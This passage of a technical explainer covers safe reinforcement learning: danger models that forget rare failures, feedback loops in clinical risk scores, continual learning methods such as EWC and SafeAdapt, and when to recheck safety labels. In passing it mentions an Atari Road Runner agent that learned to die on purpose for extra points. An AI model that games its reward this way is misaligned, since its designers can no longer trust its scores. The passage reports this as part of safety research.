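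| Specificity (share of survivors the model classifies correctly) | 0.44 | 0.27 |

The retrained models tended to underestimate risk. This error appears as false alarms because the researchers reset the threshold after every update to catch 90 percent of deaths. With a fixed threshold, which many blockers use, the lower scores would lead to missed dangers instead.

These figures may mix two effects, because the simulation also turned 1 percent of the correctly predicted survivors into deaths, to represent patients whom doctors neglect because of a low score. Such patients look healthy, so the threshold has to drop a long way to catch them. This could explain why averting ten times as many deaths did fairly little extra damage. Average specificity over all rounds was 0.60 with no influence on care, 0.48 at the 5 percent rate and 0.41 at 50 percent. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining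 impairs a model even with little or no neglect. Across the conditions in the 2023 version, one retraining reduced specificity by 9 to 39 percent.

They tried two repairs, and neither fully restored the model. One dropped every patient whose care a prediction had changed. That removes the false labels, but it also removes many of the highest-risk patients, just as deleting all blocked attempts would remove the robot's most dangerous ones. The other added a marker for these patients, but models relied on it too heavily and did worse on new patients. Both repairs require a record of which patients were affected, and in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to start keeping one.

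Preventing harm with one model can also make the training data worse for another. In a second test, acting on a kidney injury model's predictions prevented some later deaths, and the researchers then trained a new model to predict death. When doctors averted half of the predicted kidney injuries, the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. A robot with separate models for slipping and falling could have the same problem, because preventing a slip may also remove an example of a fall from the second model's training data.

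### Where repeated retraining leads

The outcome depends on how people or software act on the score. Suppose patients have a 50 percent risk without treatment and a 10 percent risk with it, and each new model is trained only on the latest records. If doctors treat a share of patients equal to the score, a first score of 50 percent leads them to treat half, and the recorded risk falls to 30 percent, which becomes the next score. The scores after that are 38 and 35 percent, and they settle near 36. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use similar figures to argue that a stable score may not be a good one, because it leads to milder treatment than the patients' untreated risk justifies.

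If doctors instead treat only patients who score above 20 percent, the first score leads them to treat every patient. The records then show a risk of 10 percent, so the next score is 10 percent and nobody gets treatment. Risk returns to 50 percent, and the scores alternate between 10 and 50 percent forever. The roof robot goes through the same loop, but the cause here is different because each model has learned its latest data perfectly. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists underestimated risk and oscillation among the dangers of retraining on data a model has influenced.

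*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a more hopeful theoretical result. Hardt assumes that part of what a model predicts does not depend on the model, such as the intrinsic quality of a recommended item, and proves that repeated retraining with suitable regularization then converges quickly to the direction of this stable part. A mortality model may have such a signal, because some patients die despite treatment. But if a blocker stops every attempt, no falls occur, and its outcome data contain no stable part.

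False alarms can also produce data that seems to confirm them. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a rule that denies a form of life support to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent. Patients with a predicted chance of 9 percent don't get the treatment and die, so the retrained model predicts a zero percent chance for the next such patient. This is similar to the blocker never letting the robot enter a safe position, but the hospital record contains real deaths that seem to prove the model right.

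### Judging a model that prevents its own predictions

The same missing outcomes can lead designers to replace a good model. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose true accuracy never changed. When its alerts raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, the observed share of adverse outcomes it caught was off by about 40 percent, and the observed share of its alerts that were correct was off by about 65 percent. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* finds that worse discrimination after deployment may be a sign of benefit.

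Ansari and colleagues correct the share of correct alerts with

$$P(D^{0}\mid A)=P(D\mid A)-\frac{CE}{P(A)}$$

where A is an alert, D is the observed harm, D⁰ is the harm that would have occurred without the model, and CE is the change in the overall rate of harm that the model caused. Suppose 10 percent of patients trigger an alert, 20 percent of these come to harm, and the model has lowered harm among all patients by 2 percentage points. CE is then −0.02, and the corrected share is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10, or 40 percent.

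In the simulations, the corrected figures closely tracked the true ones. The method assumes that the model makes one yes-or-no prediction per patient and affects care only through alerts. It also needs a sound estimate of how much the treatment helps. For a blocker, that estimate requires knowing what would have happened if the blocked steps had gone ahead, which is the information that is missing.

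### Leaving some cases unprotected

The most direct way to observe the missing outcomes is to withhold the model in some randomly chosen cases. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe how to do this for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that aspirin can make less likely. Doctors would treat a randomly chosen group of patients according to normal practice, without calculating the score, and the next version of the score would be trained on that group. Untreated patients who had a score can't replace this group, because most of them had low scores.

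The group has to be large enough to train an accurate score, but everyone in it loses the benefit of the current score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, with the right group size, the total cost for a population of N people grows no faster than N to the power 2/3. For a population 1,000 times larger, this limit is 100 times higher, so the limit per person is a tenth as high. The proof assumes that risks drift gradually and that the score's squared error shrinks in proportion to the number of training examples.

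A random group would miss most rare dangers. If a harm affects 1 person in 100,000, a group of 10,000 probably contains no cases. This method is also unacceptable for a catastrophe the designers want never to happen. The roof robot would sometimes have to work without its blocker, and it would have to fall to produce each useful example.

### Failures of weaker agents

An earlier version of an agent fails more often than the finished one, and its failures may already be on record. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues used failures from earlier versions to study rare failures. If the finished agent fails once in a million runs and an early version once in a thousand, collecting 100 failures takes about 100 million runs of the finished agent but only about 100,000 of the early version.

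The approach assumes that the finished agent fails in the same kinds of situations as the early one, only less often. In the Atari blocking experiments, the Pong blocker also worked on agents with other designs, which supports this assumption. But a weaker Road Runner agent might never have found the corner where the trained one learned to die for extra points. The method will miss failures that require skill. For example, early data from a clumsy robot would show it slipping while walking along the rim, but only an agile robot would lean out over the gutter to reach the moss behind it.

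Designers can test the assumption before relying on it by training a danger model on the first version's failures and checking whether it predicts the second version's. If the model misses many of those failures, it is unlikely to do better on the third version's.

### Danger in a learned simulator

Designers can also generate dangerous states instead of waiting for them. Reddy and colleagues (2019) and Rahtz and colleagues (2022) worked on versions of this idea, in which a learned simulator produces possible situations and people label them. Designers can then collect as many simulated examples of a danger, such as falling off a roof, as they want.

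Using clips from a simulator could remove most of the labeling time. A person watching the experienced Pong agent would have needed about 110 days to see 120 attempted catastrophes. If half of the simulator's clips showed an attempted catastrophe and each clip took ten seconds to judge, the person would see 120 in 40 minutes.

The method assumes that the simulator simulates dangers accurately and that people can recognize them. A simulator trained only on safe walks along the roof may show the robot gliding past the edge in midair, and a person couldn't label that clip sensibly. If the designers keep retraining the simulator on the robot's latest experience, it can forget falls just as a danger model can. People would also label dangers they can't see in a clip, such as a rotten board under the moss, as "safe".

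*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* tests a related design on a real robot arm, which has to lift an open bag of candy without spilling it. People label recorded camera images as spilled or not spilled. A network trained on these labels then scores imagined states in a learned simulator, and a safety critic Q trains on the results. At each moment, a filter picks the action closest to the task policy's proposal among the actions a that satisfy

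$$Q(z,a)-\epsilon \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big(Q(z,a_{\text{safe}})-\epsilon\big)$$

Here z is the simulator's description of the current situation, a_safe is the action of a separate safety policy, and ε is a small allowance for error. α limits how much of the remaining safety margin one step may use.

The usual training data come only from the cautious safety policy, so the critic has good data for the right side of the inequality but almost none for the left. With α at 0.85, ε at 0.05 and a score of 1 for the safest action, a proposal needs a score of at least 0.86. If the critic's score for an unfamiliar action is 0.3 too high, an action with a true score of 0.6 passes.

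*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* fills half of the buffer with the task policy's actions. These runs take place in the simulator, so unsafe actions cause no real spills. The filter was then tested on a lifting motion that always spilled the candy without intervention. A critic trained without the mixed data allowed erratic movements, and the candy spilled in 20 percent of trials. The critic trained with the mixed data had fewer violations and let the robot slide the bag along the table. Each method was tested on only ten trajectories, so 20 percent is about two spills.

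In a larger test with 60 trials per method, the full system completed the task safely 80 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for a filter that switches to the safety policy when it detects danger. Neither filter allowed a spill. Both used mixed data, so the improvement came from how the full system corrects actions.

A danger model that retrains on a cautious agent's data ends up with the same kind of one-sided buffer, but the remedy is of limited use for retraining because it assumes that the task policy stays fixed while the critic learns. If the policy changes later, it may propose actions that neither half of the buffer contains. The labels also still come from recordings of real failures, which are easy to collect when the failure is spilled candy but not when it is a fall from a roof.

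### Danger sequences from a teacher

Sanchez and colleagues' fear memory compares an agent's latest observations with examples from a teacher. It needs few examples. The researchers supplied 38 dangerous sequences and 38 harmless ones, each three steps long. They made the dangerous ones by starting the simulated agent somewhere safe and moving it toward the danger within three actions. With a physical robot, a person could stage such an approach and stop just before the accident.

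The agents then trained for 1,000 episodes of at most 150 steps. The threshold in the table is the level of similarity to a dangerous sequence that triggers the penalty. The averages are over five runs.

| Agent | Average episode length | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 61 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 | 0.001 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 | 0.000 |
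| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 | 0.001 |

With a low or middle threshold, the agents survived 12 to 18 percent longer than the agent without fear. With a high threshold, they ended their episodes slightly sooner. None of them reached the goal more than occasionally, while a method that starts from a known good policy earns an average reward of 0.769. The supplied memories therefore made the agents somewhat more cautious but did not make them useful. Sanchez and colleagues attribute part of this failure to a learning algorithm that explores poorly.

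The agents with a memory of single images did worst. That memory produced a small constant penalty, so the agents learned to walk into the danger, which ended the episode early and reduced their total penalty. A sequence carries more information than a single image because it distinguishes approaching the road from standing near it.

Three steps is still a short warning, so a memory of this kind would miss dangers that build up slowly, such as a battery that runs down until the robot stops halfway along a ledge. Even a danger in the memory may go unnoticed if a different angle or lighting makes the agent's observations look unlike the teacher's.

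## When remembering danger does harm

A danger model that keeps training on every old failure will continue to raise the false alarms those failures cause. An old danger label can become false if the robot becomes more skillful or the owner puts up a railing, but a robot that still avoids the place never collects the data that would correct the label.

### Early failures and overcautious agents

Agents often learn too much from their early experiences, which researchers call primacy bias. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* argues that penalties for failure make this worse. An agent that fails often at the start stops exploring, so it collects little evidence that could correct what it learned first.

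The paper demonstrates this in a grid world where an agent must cross an island without stepping into water. There were four maps, so the agent couldn't memorize a route. A deep Q-network soon gave low values to all states, risky or not, and then moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start. This kept it out of the water, but it rarely reached the goal. A second agent received one extra input, its distance from the nearest water. It gave low values only to the risky squares, explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

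In most tasks nobody can supply that distance, so the proposed method learns it. A network estimates the probability that the agent will be in an unsafe state after one step, two steps and so on, up to a limit. The agent receives these probabilities as part of its input. They don't block or penalize anything, so the agent can learn how cautious to be at each distance. The table compares CPO with and without this input. CPO restricts each policy update to keep expected cost within a limit.

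| Task | Measure | CPO | CPO with safety input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turning a pen | Return | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| | Pens dropped in training | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| Driving in traffic | Success rate | 9% | 47% |
| | Total cost in training | 2,715 | 1,997 |
| Navigating around hazards | Return | 6.25 | 11.63 |
| | Cost per 100 steps | 1.61 | 1.49 |

Results varied widely between runs, especially in driving, but reward rose and failures fell in all three tasks. So the plain agents were too cautious because they couldn't tell risky states from safe ones, not because they remembered too much.

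Two other tests in the paper are evidence against forgetting as a cure. Resetting the agent's network during training, an established remedy for primacy bias, led to significantly more failures and little improvement in performance. Training the safety network only on the current policy's data also worked worse than training it on data from a range of past policies, although the paper's method eventually discards the oldest data.

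### Forgetting on purpose

Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, propose a method that deliberately deletes data. Their agents learn a "safe set" of states that lie on successful routes to a goal, and plan movements that stay close to it. An agent that starts with too few demonstrations often fails to reach the goal. Each failed run adds more states that aren't on a successful route, so the safe set shrinks. In one navigation task, it had practically vanished after 50 updates, and the agent stayed where it started.

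Their remedy, optimistic forgetting, checks the agent's return over the last 25 episodes. If the return is below 0.5 on a normalized scale, the agent drops those 25 episodes from its buffer. The rule deletes the newest data, whereas an ordinary buffer deletes the oldest. (The published listing differs slightly from this description and, read literally, also drops data every 25 episodes regardless of return.)

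With the rule, an agent that had to steer around a block needed 25 demonstrations instead of 125. In a harder version, where the agent controlled its acceleration instead of its velocity, it learned to reach the goal with 125 demonstrations, which it had never done without the rule. Quessy and colleagues report only returns for these experiments, not collisions, so the rule may also have caused more accidents.

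The rule would be risky on the roof because its only measure of an episode is the return. A robot that spends all day in the middle of the roof gets a low return, and so does one that falls off in the first minute. Deleting the first episode does no harm, but the second may be the only record of a fall. Quessy and colleagues' agents had some protection, because their original demonstrations included deliberate collisions and the rule removes only recent episodes. Designers of a danger model could go further and exempt every episode that contains a failure or a near miss.

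Excess caution can also be corrected without deleting anything. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a maze with two routes. The short route has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long one always has a cost of 4. The cost limit is 5. With a guard in 15 percent of episodes, the short route's average cost is 4.7, but it exceeds the limit in the worst 5 percent of cases, so a risk-averse agent should take the long route. An established risk-averse method learned to do so in only 60 percent of runs. In the others it took neither route, probably because it overestimated the cost of the long one.

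McCarthy and colleagues trained several cost critics and made the agent explore as if the cost were lower wherever the critics disagreed. The agent then found the long route in every run. With a guard in 10 percent of episodes, the success rate rose from 30 to 80 percent.

However, critics can disagree about a place simply because they have had no recent data from it, whether it is a harmless place the agent wrongly avoids or a real danger it has long avoided. After a year at position 2, the roof robot's critics might disagree about the rim, and optimism would then send the robot there. McCarthy and colleagues aim for a safe final policy and do not guarantee safety during training, so their method is better suited to a simulator than to a real roof.

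### Protecting weights instead of examples

Designers who can't keep old data can try to protect what the network learned from it. The best-known way is elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

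Here θ* holds the weights at the end of the old training, and λ sets how much the old task counts. F_i measures how important weight i was. It is the squared sensitivity of the log-probability of the network's output to that weight, averaged over the old data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on more important weights. Once the designers have computed F, they no longer need the old data.

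For example, in the small linear danger model with overlapping positions, position 1 (the rim) has features (1, 0) and position 2 has features (0.6, 0.8). After learning from falls, the model has weights (0.096, 0), so it scores the rim at 0.096. Ordinary training on position 2 with the label 0 changes both weights and lowers the rim's score to 0.061. The rim's score depends only on the first weight, so F is 1 for that weight and 0 for the other. With EWC, training therefore leaves the first weight at 0.096 and moves the second to −0.072, which lowers position 2's score to 0 and keeps the rim's at 0.096.

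The EWC penalty also resists justified corrections, because it doesn't distinguish outdated lessons from ones that still hold. Suppose the owner puts up a railing and the correct score at the rim becomes 0. If the new loss is half the squared error and λ is 9, the loss plus the penalty is lowest when the first weight is 0.086. A blocker with a threshold of 0.08 would keep stopping the robot, no matter how many harmless visits to the rim the new data contained.

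Real networks also don't separate old and new lessons this neatly, because most weights affect both. Still, EWC worked well when Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained agents on ten Atari games in turn. They counted human-level play as 1 point per game. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 because agents forgot earlier games as they learned new ones, while agents with EWC learned to play several. Constraining all weights equally worked badly on a series of image tasks, because it left too little freedom to learn anything new. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the image experiments in a paper with the same title and found that networks with EWC forgot much less but learned new tasks slightly less well.

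### Damaged robots and a coffee mug

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can remember old tasks while obeying a safety rule. In two of its three simulated environments, a running robot (HalfCheetah or the four-legged Ant) must stay below a speed limit while it repeatedly loses legs and gets them back, with a change every million steps. Each step above the limit counts as one violation.

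The researchers compared ordinary PPO with three safe methods (CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID) and two continual-learning methods (PPO with EWC, and experience replay). They also designed two combinations. Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward and protects the policy's weights with EWC. CF-EWC leaves the reward unchanged but protects weights less if they mattered in high-cost steps, so that the agent can forget unsafe behavior more easily.

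In the tables, forgetting is the reward an agent has lost when it returns to an earlier task, as a share of the reward it gained by training on that task. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | HalfCheetah: reward | Forgetting | Cost | Ant: reward | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 |
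| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 2,676 | 0.001 | 1,010 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 2,689 | 0.013 | 801 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 | – | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 3,740 | 0.006 | 11,209 |

In the third environment, a robot arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands in the way, and the cost is the angle at which it tilts.

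| Method | Success rate | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.89 | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 0.85 | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.12 | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.01 | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 0.88 | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 0.14 | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 0.79 | 0.510 | 126,259 |

Coursey and colleagues conclude that safe methods tend to forget more and that continual-learning methods tend to break the safety rule. EWC clearly fits the second finding, since it broke the rule often in every environment unless the reward included a penalty for doing so. Experience replay broke the rule less on HalfCheetah, mainly because its robot ran slowly, and the method ran out of memory in the other two environments.

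The first finding is less general. CPO forgot the most in all three environments, but CPPO-PID forgot no more than PPO on HalfCheetah, and PPO-Lag forgot almost nothing on Ant. With the robot arm, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID had little to forget because they had hardly learned the tasks.

Safe EWC had the lowest safety cost on both running robots, but it earned about a fifth less reward than PPO with EWC on HalfCheetah and a quarter less on Ant. Some loss is unavoidable when reward rises with speed and the safety rule limits speed. The loss was much larger with the arm, where the success rate dropped from 88 to 14 percent. CF-EWC, which makes unsafe behavior easier to forget, made no reliable difference to safety cost.

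These forgetting scores are based on reward or task success, so they don't measure whether an agent remembered the danger. The costs just after a task change are a closer measure. When the arm switched from the faucet to the button, CPO's cost rose sharply, although the rule about the mug had not changed. Unfamiliar movements could explain the first rise, but the cost rose again the second time CPO switched to the button, after it had already practiced that task. The second rise is better evidence that CPO had forgotten how to avoid the mug. Safe EWC avoided these jumps, though an arm that rarely completes its task may also have fewer chances to hit the mug.

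Both EWC combinations protect the policy network. Safe EWC also trains a cost critic to monitor safety but does not protect the critic's weights, so the benchmark does not test whether EWC would keep a danger model from forgetting.

### A guarantee for policy updates

EWC only discourages changes to important weights, so a strong enough reward can still override it. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses hard limits instead. The method starts with a policy that is safe on an old task and a list of the unsafe actions in each state. It then calculates how far each weight can move, even if all the others move too, before the policy might prefer an unsafe action. After every update on the new task, it moves any weight that has passed its limit back to that limit.

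The method certifies a state if the probabilities of its safe actions add up to more than M/(1 + M), where M is the number of safe actions. For example, if three of four actions are safe and their probabilities total more than 3/4, at least one of them has a probability above 1/4. The unsafe action has a probability below 1/4, so it can't be the policy's first choice. The method computes a lower bound on the total for all weights within the limits, so the guarantee holds before anyone runs the updated policy.

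The guarantee is that the updated policy will never choose an unsafe action on the old task. It rests on these assumptions:

- The states and actions are finite in number, and the list of unsafe actions is complete.
- Every state has at least one safe action.
- The original policy already passes the probability test in every state that has an unsafe action.
- The agent always takes its most probable action.

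Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross the ice without falling into a hole, and the holes are in different places in the old and new tasks. After training on the new lake, agents reached the goal there under every method. Back on the old lake, agents trained with SafeAdapt avoided the holes in all runs, compared with 60 percent for EWC and 10 percent for unrestricted training. In a second game, the agent must collect apples and avoid poisoned ones. Back on the old layout, agents avoided the poisoned apples under all three methods, but they earned on average only about half the original policy's reward. Agents trained with EWC or unrestricted training would also have chosen an unsafe action in 7 percent of the states where one was available.

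SafeAdapt does not guarantee that the agent will avoid holes in the new lake, and it may leave too little freedom to learn the new task. On the largest lake, with 64 squares, performance on the new task dropped modestly. SafeAdapt also protects false labels as firmly as true ones. If the list forbids stepping out to the rim, the robot will stay back even after the owner puts up a railing, until the designers correct the list and recalculate the limits.

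The guarantee covers a policy, but designers could try the same construction on a danger model. They would limit its weights to a range in which every stored danger state still scores above the blocking threshold, so the model could keep learning without forgetting those states. It could still forget similar states that nobody had stored, and the range would be much harder to calculate for camera images than for a grid.

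### When to recheck a danger label

In these benchmarks, the researchers change the task, so an old danger label may no longer be true. In the avoidance loop, the roof stays the same, and falls disappear from the robot's data because it succeeds in avoiding them. The old label is usually still true, so forgetting it brings no benefit.

EWC and SafeAdapt could still help in the loop, because neither needs new examples of danger. But EWC has to record the weights and their importance at a particular moment, such as a change of task. In the loop, the falls leave the data gradually, so the designers would have to choose that moment themselves, while the falls are still in the buffer and the danger model still recognizes them.

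*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that fixed safety constraints can become either unsafe or too conservative when the world changes. An old danger label becomes false when a railing is added, and an old safe label becomes false when a board rots. The two errors call for different treatment because the robot misses some moss in the first case but can fall in the second.

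Safe labels should therefore expire on their own. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) points out that states an agent has found to be safe stay safe in an unchanging world, but that the safe region can shrink in a changing one. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) turns this into a formula. If l is the lowest plausible safety margin of an option, each update sets

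$$l_{\text{new}}=\max\big(l_{\text{old}}-L,\;\; \mu-\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma\big)$$

where L allows for how much the world may have changed since the last update, μ is the current estimate of the margin, σ is its uncertainty and β sets the level of caution. Suppose position 3 has a margin of 0.30 and L is 0.01 per day. Without new measurements that support a higher margin, the position loses its safe status after 30 days.

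Danger labels should not expire this way. A reasonable rule is to recheck a label only if something it depended on has changed, or if the agent has been in the labelled state unharmed more often than the label would predict. The change may be in the roof, in the robot's body or, for states many steps before a failure, in the robot's policy. A label's age is not a reason to recheck it, and neither are attempts that a blocker stopped, because the robot never reached the rim.

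The label should stay in force during the check, which should be done where a failure would do little damage, such as in a reliable simulator or with the robot on a safety line. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) describes a method for tuning flying robots in changing conditions, and assumes a backup controller that remains safe throughout. The roof robot would similarly need a reliable way to retreat, so it makes sense to start checking at the outer edge of the danger zone and work inward.

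If the slip rate at the rim were still 1 percent, the robot would have only a 5 percent chance of taking 299 steps without slipping. About 300 steps on a safety line without a slip are therefore good evidence that the old rate no longer holds. Showing with the same confidence that the new rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 steps without a slip. If the robot completes the test without slipping, the designers can relabel the rim, but they should keep the old record, with its date and a note that there was no railing, so they can restore the label if the owner takes the railing down.
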